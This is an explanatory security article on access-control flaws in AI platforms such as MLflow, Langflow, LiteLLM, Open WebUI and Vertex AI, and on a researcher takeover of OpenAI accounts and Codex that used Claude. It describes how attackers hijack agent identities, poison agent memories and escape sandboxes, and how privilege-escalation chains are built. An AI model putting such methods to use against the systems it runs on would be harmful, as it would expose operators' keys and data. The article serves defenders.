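Much of the confusion comes from the word "latest". It was accurate when huntr reserved the first number in January 2026, but MLflow had shipped the fix by the time huntr published the record in April, and huntr has not revised its entry since. The databases don't connect the two numbers either. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-419* (2026) does not include CVE-2026-2652 among the other identifiers it lists for CVE-2026-0545. The CVE programme has kept both numbers, although it withdrew one for Ray partly because it overlapped with an older one.

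Huntr scored the flaw twice, at 9.1 when the description covered only the job routes and at 8.6 when it also covered traces. Red Hat, which ships MLflow in some of its OpenShift AI packages, scored CVE-2026-0545 at 8.1 because it considered the attack harder to carry out.

Relying on the narrower record could do more harm. Red Hat's suggested workaround for CVE-2026-0545 was to turn off job execution. That closes the job routes, but an operator who did only this on version 3.9.0 would have left the trace and assistant routes open. Red Hat later released corrected packages for OpenShift AI 3.4.

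The other record has a smaller error. OSV's *GHSA-75cm-x2w3-8mgf* (2026), a copy of GitHub's warning about CVE-2026-2652, lists 3.11.0 as the first fixed version, but its description gives 3.10.0, which MLflow's changelog supports. A security scanner that relies on GitHub's version number will raise false alarms about 3.10.0 and 3.10.1. One that relies on Snyk's entry for CVE-2026-0545 will raise them about every version of MLflow, however new.

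### Adding a route and protecting it are separate tasks

MLflow's lookup function was in effect a list of what to protect, and such a list goes out of date whenever a developer adds a route without updating it. The changelog for 3.10.0 shows how easily this can happen. Developers added routes for creating, cancelling, searching and deleting prompt optimization jobs in two code changes, then put them under access control in a third. All three changes went into 3.10.0, so the routes were protected when they were released. If the third had missed the release, 3.10.0 would have fixed one gap but left the new routes unprotected.

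Rapid7's *CVE-2026-3198* describes the same problem in a list of permissions. MLflow 3.9.0 used a table to match each type of request to the permission check it needed, but the table had no entries for the three requests that list the LLM gateway's stored secrets, endpoints and model definitions. Users still had to log in, but anyone with an account could make these requests, whatever their role.

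The problem can also occur without two frameworks or a central list, as it did in Langflow, an open-source platform where users build AI agents and workflows by connecting blocks on a screen. One of Langflow's routes checks whether a piece of Python code is valid. The security firm Horizon3.ai's *H3-2025-0025* explains that the route ran the submitted code to check it and required no login. A stranger could therefore take over the server and reach any data source connected to it. GCVE (2025) credits Naveen Sunkavally of Horizon3.ai with discovering the flaw, CVE-2025-3248, and CISA lists it among those that attackers have used.

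Langflow's developers fixed it in version 1.3.0 by requiring a login on that route, but this did not protect any other route. In January 2026 they disclosed CVE-2026-21445, which affected three routes for monitoring the platform. People who had not logged in could use them to read users' conversations and transaction histories and to delete messages. GCVE's *GHSA-C5CP-VX83-JHQX* (2026) attributes the flaw to a missing line of code. Langflow's developers protect a route by adding a login requirement to it, and they had not added one to these three. Tenable's *Langflow < 1.7.1 Monitor API Authentication Bypass* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 9.1.

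In MLflow, the developers had to remember to update a function in a different file from the route. In Langflow, the login requirement sits next to the route, so a reviewer is more likely to notice if it is missing. But both designs break the principle of fail-safe defaults, because a route is open unless someone protects it.

### Routes that are public on purpose

Some routes have to work without a login, and denying by default does not protect them because a developer has deliberately exempted them. These routes are dangerous if they let the public do more than it should.

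Langflow users can publish a workflow, called a flow, for anyone to run. The server therefore has a route that builds a public flow without requiring a login. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-379* (2026), this route also accepted an optional description of a flow from the caller and used it in place of the published one. A flow can contain Python code, so a stranger could send code and have the server run it. This vulnerability is CVE-2026-33017, with a severity score of 9.8.

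OSV's *CVE-2026-33017* distinguishes this flaw from the one in the code-checking route, which Langflow's developers fixed by requiring a login. Requiring a login here would have fixed this flaw too, but it would have defeated the purpose of a public flow. The route needed a limit on its input so that a stranger could run only the flow the owner had published. Langflow's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.9.0, in April 2026.

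Four months later, a related problem appeared on a newer public route that lets one AI agent call another. Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report on an IBM advisory, describes the flaw, CVE-2026-19286. This time Langflow's developers had recognised the danger and added a restriction to stop callers from running code through the route, but it did not work properly. If an operator had turned the feature on and published an agent that needed no login, a stranger could run code on the server.

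An open route can be dangerous even if it has no obvious connection to running code. Langflow served users' profile pictures without a login. *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), by the security company CrowdSec, reports that the route did not restrict callers to the picture folder, so a stranger could use it to fetch any file that Langflow could open, including the one that held the secret key for signing login tokens. Version 1.7.1 fixed the flaw, but CrowdSec advises operators to replace the key as well, because a key stolen before the upgrade would still work afterwards.

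The login route itself has to be public, and Langflow's default automatic login gave any caller a full session as a superuser, the platform's highest role. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) reports that earlier fixes made the resulting tokens expire sooner but still let strangers obtain them. This gave little protection, since a stranger whose token had expired could request another. IBM disclosed the remaining flaw, CVE-2026-93680, in October 2026, and The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports that version 1.13.0 fixes it. Until an operator upgraded or turned off automatic login, adding a login check to every other route would not have kept strangers out, because the server was giving them valid tokens.

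## How does a platform come to accept the wrong token?

Langflow's automatic login gave strangers valid tokens. A server can also fail by accepting a token it should refuse. Even when an operator has turned on login and protected every route, strangers can still get in if the code that inspects tokens omits a check.

### Five things to check

Many organisations use single sign-on, in which one login service checks a person's password and then issues tokens that other applications accept in place of the password. These tokens are often short signed statements. Suppose Maya, a researcher, logs in at 9 a.m. and her company's login service issues her a token for its experiment tracker. The tracker has to check five parts of the token.

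| Part of the token | Value in Maya's token | What gets in if the tracker skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's login service | A token from another login service, where user 4821 may be someone else |
| Signature | A code computed from the rest of the token with the issuer's secret key | A token that a stranger wrote, naming any user they like |
| Audience | The experiment tracker | A genuine token that Maya received for another application, presented by whoever runs that application |
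| Expiry | 5 p.m. today | A token that someone copied from a log file months ago |
| Subject | User 4821 | Anyone with a valid token, if the tracker takes the user's name from elsewhere in the request |

The tracker can't trust the other four parts until it has verified the signature. If someone changes "4821" to the administrator's number, the signature no longer matches. The tracker also has to verify the signature with a key that it already associates with the company's login service. If it fetched the key from an address given in the token, a forger could sign with their own key and supply the address of the matching public key. A valid signature proves who wrote the token but not who is presenting it. Once the signing key has leaked, the signature proves nothing, which is why CrowdSec told Langflow's operators to replace theirs.

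Expiry limits how long a stolen copy is useful. But if the company dismisses Maya at noon, her token still works until five unless the tracker also checks for cancelled tokens.

The audience check is easy to forget because logins work normally without it. Suppose Maya also uses the company login on a site for ordering lunch, and the site's operator keeps a copy of her token. The token is genuine and unexpired, and it identifies Maya, so a tracker that doesn't check the audience will let the operator in as her.

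Some tokens, such as LiteLLM's virtual keys, have no readable contents. When an outside login provider issues a token of this kind, the application usually has to send it back to the provider to find out what it is, and learns only what the reply contains.

### LiteLLM: a refusal that let the caller in

LiteLLM, like Bifrost, can connect language models to outside tools through MCP. Its MCP interface has a separate login routine from the rest of the gateway because it has to handle two kinds of token. Some callers present a LiteLLM key. Others present a token from a service such as GitHub or Atlassian, obtained through OAuth, a standard that lets a person authorise one program to act for them at another service without giving it their password. LiteLLM is supposed to pass this second kind of token to the tool server that needs it.

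The routine first ran LiteLLM's ordinary key check on whatever token arrived. A GitHub token fails that check, as it should, with a 401 or 403 error. As Shriki explains, the routine caught this error before it could end the request. It then created an empty identity and carried on. A made-up string fails the key check in the same way, so anyone who could reach the gateway could send arbitrary text as a token and receive a working session. The flaw is CVE-2026-59822.

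This is an unusually clear case of failing open. The routine let the caller in when the key check worked properly and rejected the token. If the check returned some other error code, the routine passed the error on and the request failed.

The developers had a reason to let requests continue after a refusal, because legitimate users with GitHub tokens would otherwise have been locked out. Their mistake was to assume that any token that was not a LiteLLM key had been issued by another service, when it might not have been issued by anyone. The code could have verified the token with the other service before opening a session, or forwarded unrecognised tokens only to tool servers that do their own login check and given the caller access to nothing else. MLflow's middleware contained a similar error, since it was written as if Flask would check any request that the middleware did not.

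LiteLLM has a setting that makes a tool server available to all keys, and an identity with no user and no rights qualified. Without that setting, such an identity should be harmless on a system that denies by default. According to Shriki, LiteLLM's documentation recommends the setting for low-risk connections such as internal knowledge bases and calendars. That advice is reasonable if "all keys" means all employees, but here the setting also gave access to anyone on the internet who could reach the gateway.

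A stranger's access then depended on which tools the operator had shared in this way. The stranger could run queries through a database tool, read repositories and create issues through a GitHub tool, or read and change files through a file tool. Replacing the example master key "sk-1234" did not prevent this, because the caller needed no LiteLLM key.

Wiz's researchers confirmed that the flaw was exploitable on hundreds of gateways open to the internet, and saw attackers use it against Wiz's decoy servers. CISA has added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, and LiteLLM has released a patch.

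### Open WebUI: a genuine token from the wrong application

Open WebUI is an open-source chat interface for language models that organisations run on their own servers. Its login flaw resembles the one in Maya's lunch site. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3652* (2026) rates the Open WebUI flaw 8.1 for severity and lists versions 0.8.0 to 0.10.2 as affected.

People can log in to Open WebUI with an account from an outside provider, such as Google. In the normal procedure, which was safe, the provider gives the user's browser a code, which Open WebUI's server exchanges for a token. The server has to prove its identity in this exchange with a secret it shares with the provider, so it can only receive a token that the provider issued to Open WebUI. The server also checks the login token's audience, which is the application the token was issued for.

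An operator could also turn on token exchange, a shortcut in which the caller supplies a provider's token directly and gets an Open WebUI session in return. Open WebUI sent the token to the provider's user-information service, which confirmed that it was valid and identified its user. The service's response never includes which application the token was issued to, and Open WebUI had no other way to determine this.

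Public providers let anyone register an application, so an attacker could set up an unrelated one with a Google login and persuade someone to use it. Google would issue the application a token for that person, which the attacker could exchange for the person's session on Open WebUI. The victim would have no chance to notice, because the attack doesn't require them to visit Open WebUI. The session carries the victim's role, so an administrator's token would give the attacker an administrator's session.

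In a published test with a mock provider, Open WebUI refused a token that the provider did not recognise. It also refused an outsider's token, because the testers had restricted logins to one company's email domain. But it accepted an employee's token that an unrelated application had obtained. The domain rule did not block this attack because the targeted account belonged to someone at the company.

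An attacker could exploit the flaw only if token exchange, which is off by default, was turned on and the victim already had an Open WebUI account. The provider also had to use the same identifier for the victim in every application, as Google, GitHub and Okta do. Microsoft's Entra ID gives each application a different identifier for the same person, so the attacker's token would not match the victim's account. This protection was lost if the operator had set Open WebUI to merge accounts that share an email address, or to use an identifier that stays the same across applications. Merging accounts sounds like routine maintenance, so an administrator could easily turn it on without seeing it as a security decision.

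Open WebUI 0.11.0 adds the missing check. It can use token introspection, a standard service through which a provider reports a token's details, to identify the application that obtained the token. It rejects the token unless that application is on a list of trusted ones.

The new check ignores the audience field. In a token that records a login, the audience is the application that asked for the login, but in an access token, which a program uses to call other services, it is the service meant to receive the token. Several providers also let an application put another application's identifier in that field. An audience check on an access token could therefore have accepted an attacker's token and left the developers thinking they had fixed the problem.

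For operators who use token exchange, upgrading to version 0.11.0 fixes the flaw only if they also supply a list of trusted applications. Without the list, the new version behaves as the old ones did. This is another fail-open default, and a stricter design would have refused all exchanges until the list existed. Operators set the list when they deploy the server and nobody can change it from the administration pages, so an intruder with an administrator's session can't add an application to it.

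Google, Microsoft Entra ID, GitHub and Feishu do not offer this kind of introspection, so the new check cannot work for them. According to OSV, token exchange has no safe configuration for these providers and operators should leave it off. Google and GitHub are among the providers whose users were most directly exposed.

### OpenAI: from a help forum to employees' accounts

OpenAI's public help forum runs on Discourse's software and servers, and visitors can log in with their OpenAI accounts. On July 25, 2026, three researchers at the security startup Hacktron, with help from Anthropic's Claude models, took control of the forum through a flaw in how it handled uploaded images. In *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), the researchers, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, say they chose the forum because they suspected its login could lead to other OpenAI services.

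They were right. A separate flaw in OpenAI's single sign-on let them take over the ChatGPT accounts of people who had logged in to the forum, as well as their accounts on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The victims, several of whom were OpenAI employees, did not have to click on anything.

Hacktron called the sign-on flaw a misconfiguration in OpenAI's identity infrastructure. OffSeq's *AI-Built Exploit and Sign-In Flaw Opened Path to Internal OpenAI Code* (2026), an AI-written summary of a SecurityWeek story, is more specific and attributes the takeover to sign-in tokens that granted excessive API permissions. A forum only needs a token that identifies the visitor, and a thief could do little with such a token elsewhere. If the forum's tokens could also be used to operate a visitor's ChatGPT and Codex accounts, whoever controlled the forum could operate those accounts too.

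According to this account, the main mistake was in how OpenAI issued the tokens. A token's scope is the set of actions it permits. A token with too wide a scope can pass all five checks in Maya's example, because it is genuine and current and names the right person.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. A day after OffSeq published its summary, The Hacker News reported that OpenAI had not publicly described the login flaw. OffSeq's description also does not make clear whether ChatGPT accepted tokens that OpenAI had meant only for the forum, which would also be an audience failure. It is clearer that the flaw was OpenAI's. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, relays Hacktron's point that the problem was in OpenAI's sign-on, not in Discourse, so control of any other service that used the same sign-on would have exposed employees' accounts in the same way.

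Hacktron reported the problem to OpenAI within a few hours of taking over the forum. That afternoon its researchers used an employee's account to show how far the access went, and they stopped testing at about 15:30 UTC. OpenAI confirmed a fix at 22:49, roughly 14 hours after the first report. According to OffSeq, OpenAI narrowed the tokens' permissions and cancelled the affected tokens and sessions, which also disabled any stolen copies.

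On September 1, OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500. In a comment that rootxharsh and colleagues reproduce, OpenAI said that its bug bounty programme explicitly excluded testing of the forum, and that the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". The rule is understandable, since Discourse runs the servers and OpenAI has little standing to invite attacks on them. But the rule was based on who ran each server, even though the danger depended on where the tokens were accepted. A researcher who kept to it would have struggled to show what control of the forum could lead to.

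### How connected accounts spread the damage

One of the employees had connected Codex to OpenAI's GitHub organisation. Hacktron's researchers used that employee's Codex to open a harmless pull request (a proposed code change) in OpenAI's main internal repository.

They did not have to break into GitHub because the employee had already authorised Codex to work there. GitHub received what looked like an ordinary request through an approved connection. A service at the end of such a chain can check its own tokens perfectly and still serve an intruder, because the wrong token entered the chain several steps earlier.

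*用魔法打败魔法，OpenAI被Claude“黑了*, a Chinese news report on the case by 李, lists Slack, Outlook, Gmail and Google Drive among the services besides GitHub that a ChatGPT or Codex account may be connected to. Someone who takes over the assistant's account may get into all of them, with whatever rights the owner gave each connection, while a stolen password to one service opens only that service.

A login's value can therefore change even if the login itself stays the same. A forum login that exposes a few chat histories becomes a far more serious risk once users connect the same account to their company's code. Hardy's compiler became dangerous in much the same way.

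A coding agent also helps an intruder use the access they have gained, because it can search a large body of code and work out how its parts fit together much faster than a human attacker could. In *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026), Erik Avakian, a security adviser and former security chief for the state of Pennsylvania, says that if someone takes over an agent or its identity, "those same capabilities can work against you."

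The repository that Hacktron reached is a monorepo, which holds the code of many projects. GitHub grants read access to a whole repository and can't restrict it to particular directories, so a connection that an employee set up for one project can read all the others. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, relays a Wall Street Journal report whose sources said the repository contains "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets".

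Changing the code is harder than reading it. Plumb points out that GitHub can require a colleague's review and automatic tests before anyone merges a pull request into the main code. Hacktron showed that an intruder could propose a change to OpenAI's code, but it did not test whether a malicious change would have passed these checks. Reviews don't stop an intruder from reading secrets, because reading doesn't require a merge.

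Hacktron's researchers avoided reading source code, but an attacker with the same token would have had no reason to hold back. The researchers described access to Slack and email as a theoretical possibility. According to OffSeq's summary, OpenAI's review found limited reading of private repository metadata and commits (records of code changes) and no confirmed access to Slack messages.

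## Why can an ordinary user act as an administrator or open another user's data?

Hacktron's researchers needed an employee's account to reach OpenAI's code, but on some AI platforms any account has been enough to take over the server. The server correctly identified the user but failed to check whether that user was allowed to do what they asked.

A server should accept a logged-in user's request only if it passes two tests:

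allowed(user, action, object) = (the user's role permits the action) AND (the user has a right to the object)

Suppose Maya, the researcher from the single sign-on example, has an ordinary account on her company's LLM gateway. She may delete virtual key 17 because her role lets her delete virtual keys and that key is hers. If the server checks only her role, she can also delete her colleagues' keys, which is horizontal escalation. If it checks only whether she has some right to an object, she can perform any action on that object. For example, her right to use the gateway would also let her change its settings, which is vertical escalation.

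Developers can easily overlook a missing test if they try out new functions with an administrator's account, because an administrator passes both tests and the function behaves the same with or without them.

Most of the documented cases in this section come from the LiteLLM gateway. DepScope, a site that collects known bugs in open-source packages, lists 58 for LiteLLM, though not all of them concern permissions. The number is high partly because several security companies have searched the code of LiteLLM, which holds many valuable keys. LiteLLM's advisories also describe which check was missing, unlike MLflow's one-line changelog entry.

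### A login check where a role check belongs

LiteLLM has a route for changing the gateway's own configuration. Only administrators should be able to use it, but the server accepted changes from anyone with a valid login. GitLab's advisory database entry, *CVE-2026-35029* (2026), states that the route "does not enforce admin role authorization". Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* explains that even users with the read-only role could edit the configuration.

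One configuration setting named the image file for the dashboard's logo, so a user could point it at a different file on the server and read that instead. The username and password of a privileged account were also settings, and a user who replaced them could log in to that account. This could also lock out the legitimate administrators, according to *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026). Another setting named Python code for handling certain requests, so a user could make the gateway run their own program. It is reasonable for administrators to have these features, but every user had them because one comparison was missing.

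DepScope lists an older flaw in the configuration route that, under certain conditions, let a malicious configuration change make the server run code. LiteLLM's developers fixed that flaw in version 1.40.16, but the route still had no role check until version 1.83.0.

That version requires the proxy administrator role, LiteLLM's highest, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026). For operators who couldn't upgrade, the only advice was to restrict who received API keys, which is awkward because LiteLLM's main purpose is to hand out keys.

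Several security companies have written about this flaw. SEC Consult's *Broken Access Control in Config Endpoint in LiteLLM* also recommends a thorough professional review of the whole product. The flaw reached the news in October 2026, after Check Point, another security company, published its findings. But GitLab's entry on the flaw dates from April 3, so operators who upgraded promptly had already been protected for about six months.

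LiteLLM had a similar flaw in its previews. Saving a new MCP tool server required the administrator role, but testing the connection first required only a valid key. Like Bifrost, LiteLLM started whatever program the request named, so any user could run commands on the gateway's server. Another preview let any user test a prompt template, and a malicious template could run code.

These two previews carried out the dangerous step, although a preview may look harmless to a developer because it leaves no permanent change. LiteLLM's developers fixed both in version 1.83.7 by restricting the MCP test to administrators and limiting what a template can do. The second approach makes sense if ordinary users have a good reason to use the function.

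### Another user's data

When a user opens a document, the request normally includes the document's identifier. If the server returns the document without checking whether that user may read it, the user can open someone else's document by sending its identifier.

AFFiNE, a document workspace rather than an AI platform, provides a simple example. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-59262* (2026), AFFiNE returned a document's edit history without checking that the user had permission to read the document. Any workspace member who supplied the document's identifier could see the full history, including editors' names and email addresses. The identifiers are long and hard to guess, which helps a little, but people routinely share them in links.

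LiteLLM had a more damaging version of this flaw. Before version 1.83.0, several of its routes included users' password hashes in their responses, so any logged-in user could get another person's hash. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that a server can compare with later login attempts. Servers should store hashes instead of passwords so that someone who steals the database doesn't get the passwords.

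The login function made this worse by accepting the hash in place of the password. Someone with an ordinary account could look up an administrator's hash and log in with it, without working out the original password.

LiteLLM's developers removed password hashes from all responses in version 1.83.0 and switched to a stronger hashing method. The old method gave two people with the same password the same hash, which made common passwords easy to spot.

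An ownership check also depends on the server identifying the user correctly. LiteLLM's support for signed login tokens cached the login provider's responses and labelled each one with the first 20 characters of the user's token. Tokens that use the same signing method begin with the same 20 characters, so a made-up token could retrieve the identity of someone who had recently logged in. Every later check would then use the wrong person's rights. The flaw illustrates why Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted stored results. Version 1.83.0 labels each response with a hash of the whole token instead. Most installations were not at risk because this kind of login is off by default.

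### Sending the provider key to the wrong server

The other flaw in the October reports, CVE-2026-59823, let an attacker redirect the gateway's outgoing requests and so expose the organisation's provider keys, according to *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026). This is a different kind of failure, called server-side request forgery. Check Point warned that an attacker could do it from any account on the gateway.

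LiteLLM adds the organisation's key to a request before sending it to a language-model provider. If a user can choose the address, they can have the key sent to their own server. The user may use the key through the gateway, but may not have a copy. The gateway therefore has to check whether the user is allowed to receive the provider key, even though the user never asks for it by name. Without that check, the gateway is another confused deputy, using its own authority at an address that someone else picked.

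LiteLLM had a similar flaw before this one and another after it. In the earlier flaw, in version 1.38.10, a user could specify the provider's address in an ordinary chat request, and the gateway would send its OpenAI key there, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1547* (2026). In the later one, CVE-2026-84377, LiteLLM checked requests for values that could redirect them but missed some sensitive fields and some ways of writing the same value, according to a security tracker run by NixOS, a Linux distribution.

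The developers could prevent this by stopping ordinary users from choosing an address, or by letting them choose one but never sending the organisation's key to it. Looking for dangerous fields is weaker, because it works only if the developers think of every field and every way of writing it. The Ray developers' attempt to recognise browsers by name had the same weakness.

### Users who can change their own role

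Users normally need to edit their own accounts, for instance to change a display name. In LiteLLM, the account record also contained the user's role. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-47102*, the server stopped users from editing other people's accounts but did not restrict which fields they could change in their own. A user could therefore set their role to proxy administrator and gain control of every user, team, key and model on the gateway, as well as its prompt history.

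Both halves of the formula appear to hold here, since the user is allowed to edit accounts and the account is their own. The mistake is to treat the record as a single object. Maya can choose her display name, but her company decides her role, even though both are stored in the same database row. The formula also relies on the role, so users who can change their own role can pass any role check in the system, even when the checks work correctly. The update function needs a list of fields that users may change, and the role should not be on it.

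Organisation administrators, who manage a single organisation within a gateway, could use the function as part of their normal work. Ordinary users first had to exploit a second flaw, CVE-2026-47101, which involved their virtual keys.

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a flaw in LiteLLM's route gate, the first check on whether a caller can reach a function. Each virtual key has a list of permitted routes, so a program can be given a key that does only one thing. But ordinary users can create their own keys, and LiteLLM saved whatever routes they listed without checking them against the user's role. A user could list routes reserved for administrators, and the gate would let the new key through.

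Obsidian Security combined these two flaws with a third that let an administrator run code. With all three, someone with the default low-privilege account could become an administrator and take over the server. Obsidian rates the combination 9.9 out of 10, according to The Hacker News (2026).

### Restrictions that exist only on the screen

A web page often hides buttons that a user isn't allowed to use. This is helpful, but it doesn't protect anything, because the user can send requests to the server without the page. The server has to check every request to see whether the user is allowed to make it.

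When a user with the viewer role logged in to LiteLLM, it gave them an API key. Whatever the pages displayed, this key gave them access to all the administrator functions, so any viewer could become an administrator. LiteLLM's developers fixed this in version 1.61.15.

An administrator is unlikely to discover such a problem by logging in as a viewer, because the screen may look right. Palmer reports that Check Point advises companies to confirm "that users with limited roles are actually limited". To do that, someone has to send the forbidden requests directly to the server and check whether it refuses them.

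LiteLLM's developers corrected these flaws over many versions.

| Flaw in LiteLLM | What the server failed to check | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer's login key | Whether the key's rights matched the viewer's role | 1.61.15 |
| CVE-2026-35029 | The caller's role, before changing the configuration | 1.83.0 |
| Password hashes | Whether the caller had a right to another user's hash | 1.83.0 |
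| MCP tool previews | The caller's role, before starting a program | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-59823 | Where the gateway was sending the provider key | 1.83.9 |
| CVE-2026-47102 | Which fields users changed in their own accounts | 1.83.10 |
| CVE-2026-47101 | Whether a new key's routes fitted its owner's role | 1.83.14 |
| CVE-2026-84377 | Some of the fields that could redirect a request | 1.88.6 and 1.96.2 |

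The October news reports could mislead an operator who read them as upgrade instructions. Palmer correctly gives 1.83.9 as the version that fixes both of Check Point's flaws, but some users could still make themselves administrators on a gateway running that version. The fix for the made-up MCP tokens described earlier did not come until version 1.84.0.

### Administrators who can run code

The last step in Obsidian Security's attack used LiteLLM's custom guardrails, which are filters that administrators write in Python for the gateway to run. A guardrail might remove customers' names from text before it goes to a model.

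LiteLLM's function for testing a guardrail ran the code in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can do. GitLab's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026) explains that the functions for creating and updating a guardrail did not apply the same protection. An administrator's code could therefore do anything the gateway's own process could do. The developers had made the opposite mistake with MCP tools, where they guarded the save function but left the preview open.

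In LiteLLM's default Docker image, that process runs as root, the account with full rights over a system. The container separates root from the host machine, so root doesn't automatically have full rights there. But everything the gateway needs is inside the container, including the provider keys and the secrets that decrypt its stored credentials.

This removed the boundary between LiteLLM's administrator role and root. LiteLLM can check an administrator's rights over users, budgets and models when someone uses one of its functions. A program running as root can bypass those functions, so LiteLLM's roles no longer limit it.

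Whether this is a flaw depends on what an administrator should be able to do. One could treat it as an intended power, because custom guardrails exist to run an administrator's code and the administrator already controls the gateway. LiteLLM's maintainers rated the flaw 2.1 out of 10. They took a similar view of a function that let administrators read files on the server, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3476* (2026) also rates at 2.1. They treated that problem as a gap in a second layer of defence because the caller already needed high privileges.

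Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* rates the guardrail flaw 7.2. Red Hat agrees that an attacker needs an administrator's rights, but it points out that the attacker gains complete control of the gateway's process and any secrets in it. GitLab rates the flaw 4.7, and its scoring differs from Red Hat's only on how much harm the attack does. The two therefore disagree about how much an administrator gains from running code, which depends on how much power one thinks the administrator already had.

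Red Hat has the better argument. A company may give the administrator role to a manager who sets budgets but would never be allowed to log in to the server. LiteLLM's developers had also put a sandbox around the test function, which would have been pointless if they thought administrators should be able to run any code.

The low rating for flaws that require administrator rights is also justified only if untrusted users can't easily get those rights. On LiteLLM, a user could become an administrator by editing their own account, and a gateway with no master key treated every caller as one.

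LiteLLM's developers extended the test function's safety checks to real guardrails in version 1.82.0. However, people found ways out of the sandbox, which the developers had built themselves. GitLab's *CVE-2026-40217* (2026) describes this escape as a separate flaw, and it was the third one in Obsidian's attack. Because the test function and real guardrails now relied on the same checks, the first fix probably gave less protection than it seemed to.

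Reports also differ on who can exploit this flaw. X41 D-Sec, the security company that reported it, rated its severity at 8.7 on the basis that a user with low privileges could exploit it. LiteLLM's advisory states that the default configuration requires an administrator's credentials. This difference mattered less once Obsidian had shown how an ordinary user could get those credentials.

The developers then replaced their sandbox with RestrictedPython, an existing tool for limiting what Python code can do. The advisory text gives 1.83.11 as the fixed version but links to 1.83.10, so 1.83.11 is the safer minimum. Even with the better sandbox, operators would be wise to give LiteLLM's administrator role only to people they would trust with the server itself.

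## How does a job get more rights than the person who started it?

An administrator who can run code on a LiteLLM gateway gets the rights of the gateway's own process. On a managed cloud service, people with much lower roles can gain rights in the same way, because the service exists to run customers' code. A job's service identity may have far more rights than the person who started the job. A user with a read-only role may therefore end up with access to a whole company's storage, even when every permission check works correctly.

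### How code gets the service identity's credentials

A job's code doesn't need a password, because the metadata service gives it a token for the job's service identity. This is mostly a good arrangement, since developers don't have to write passwords into their code, where other people may find them, and the tokens expire quickly.

The metadata service answers any request that comes from the machine and has no information about who wrote the program that sent it. Code added by an intruder gets the same token as the company's own code, and the intruder can usually copy the token and use it on another computer.

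The harm depends on what the identity is allowed to do. Google runs many of its services under accounts called service agents. Google Cloud's *Service agents* explains that Google automatically gives each one a role on the customer's project, the unit that holds a team's data, machines and permissions. Google Cloud's *使用 IAM 进行 Vertex AI 访问权限控制*, a Chinese edition of its access-control guide, warns that a service agent's rights may include reading all the storage and data tables in the project. Broad defaults like these save customers from listing in advance which data a job will need. But customers may not know that a service has these rights, since they never had to decide whether to grant them.

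### Working out what a user can really do

A permissions page lists the rights that an administrator gave a user. What the user can really do is often more than that:

effective rights of a user = the user's own rights + the effective rights of every identity whose code the user can change or whose credentials the user can read

"Effective rights" appears on both sides because one identity may be able to change another's code. The calculation starts with the user's own rights and adds those of every identity the user can reach. It then adds the rights of any further identities that the new rights make reachable, and repeats until a round adds nothing. Being able to start a new job under an identity counts as being able to change its code, since the user supplies the program.

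Suppose Tom, an auditor at Maya's company, has the viewer role on a project. The project contains a notebook cluster, a group of machines that researchers use through their browsers to write and run code. The cluster's service identity can read all the project's storage, and the platform lets anyone who can view the cluster open a command window on it.

| Round | What Tom reaches | What it adds |
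|---|---|---|
| Start | His own viewer role | He can see the cluster and open a command window on it |
| 1 | The cluster's service identity, through the command window | He can read every file in the project's storage |
| 2 | A database account, because a researcher left its password in a stored file | He can change customer records |
| 3 | Nothing more | The calculation ends |

The permissions page still lists Tom as a viewer. The company could stop him at the start by requiring a separate permission for the command window. It could also restrict the service identity to the folder of training data, so that Tom could run commands but would find little to read. The second measure would also work against people who get onto the cluster another way.

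A token's scope can reduce the effective rights. If the token allows only storage operations, its holder cannot use it to exercise the identity's other rights.

### A viewer with root access on Vertex AI

Shparaga and Hasson (2026), of the security company XM Cyber, describe a real case much like Tom's in *Double Agent*. They found two ways for a user of Vertex AI, as Google's AI platform was then called, to obtain a service agent's token. One was through Ray clusters that Google runs for customers, and the other was through Agent Engine, which runs AI agents that customers have built.

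| | Ray on Vertex AI | Agent Engine |
|---|---|---|
| Permission needed at the start | `aiplatform.persistentResources.get` and `aiplatform.persistentResources.list` | `aiplatform.reasoningEngines.update` |
| What it is meant to allow | Seeing clusters and their details | Updating an agent that is already running |
| How the user gets to run code | A command window in Google's web console | New code in one of the agent's tools |
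| Identity gained | Custom Code Service Agent | Reasoning Engine Service Agent |
| Main rights gained | Reading and writing storage, logs and data tables | Reading storage, chat sessions and the agents' memories |

The Ray case is more surprising because Google includes both starting permissions in its read-only Vertex AI Viewer role. The web console showed viewers a link to a command window with root access on the head node, the machine that coordinates the cluster. From there they could request the service agent's token from the metadata service. Ray gives everyone inside a cluster the same rights, so a viewer role can protect a cluster only if viewers can't get in.

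The token's scope limited the damage. The service agent's role included the right to obtain tokens for service accounts, which could have let an attacker gain those accounts' permissions too. But Shparaga and Hasson found that the token they extracted did not work for operations on identities and permissions.

In Agent Engine, an agent's tools are ordinary Python functions. Someone allowed to update the agent can put their own code in a tool, and it runs the next time anyone uses that tool. The attacker needed no storage rights in the victim's project, because Google accepted updates staged in public storage owned by any account. The service agent also has permission to change an agent's memories, so an attacker could alter what the agent relies on in later conversations.

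Google told the researchers that both services were "working as intended", but passed the report to its product team to decide whether a change was needed. Shparaga and Hasson replied that customers would have to protect themselves in the meantime, since the risky configuration was still the default. They advised giving the cluster permissions only to people who need to use the machines, and tightly controlling who may update agents.

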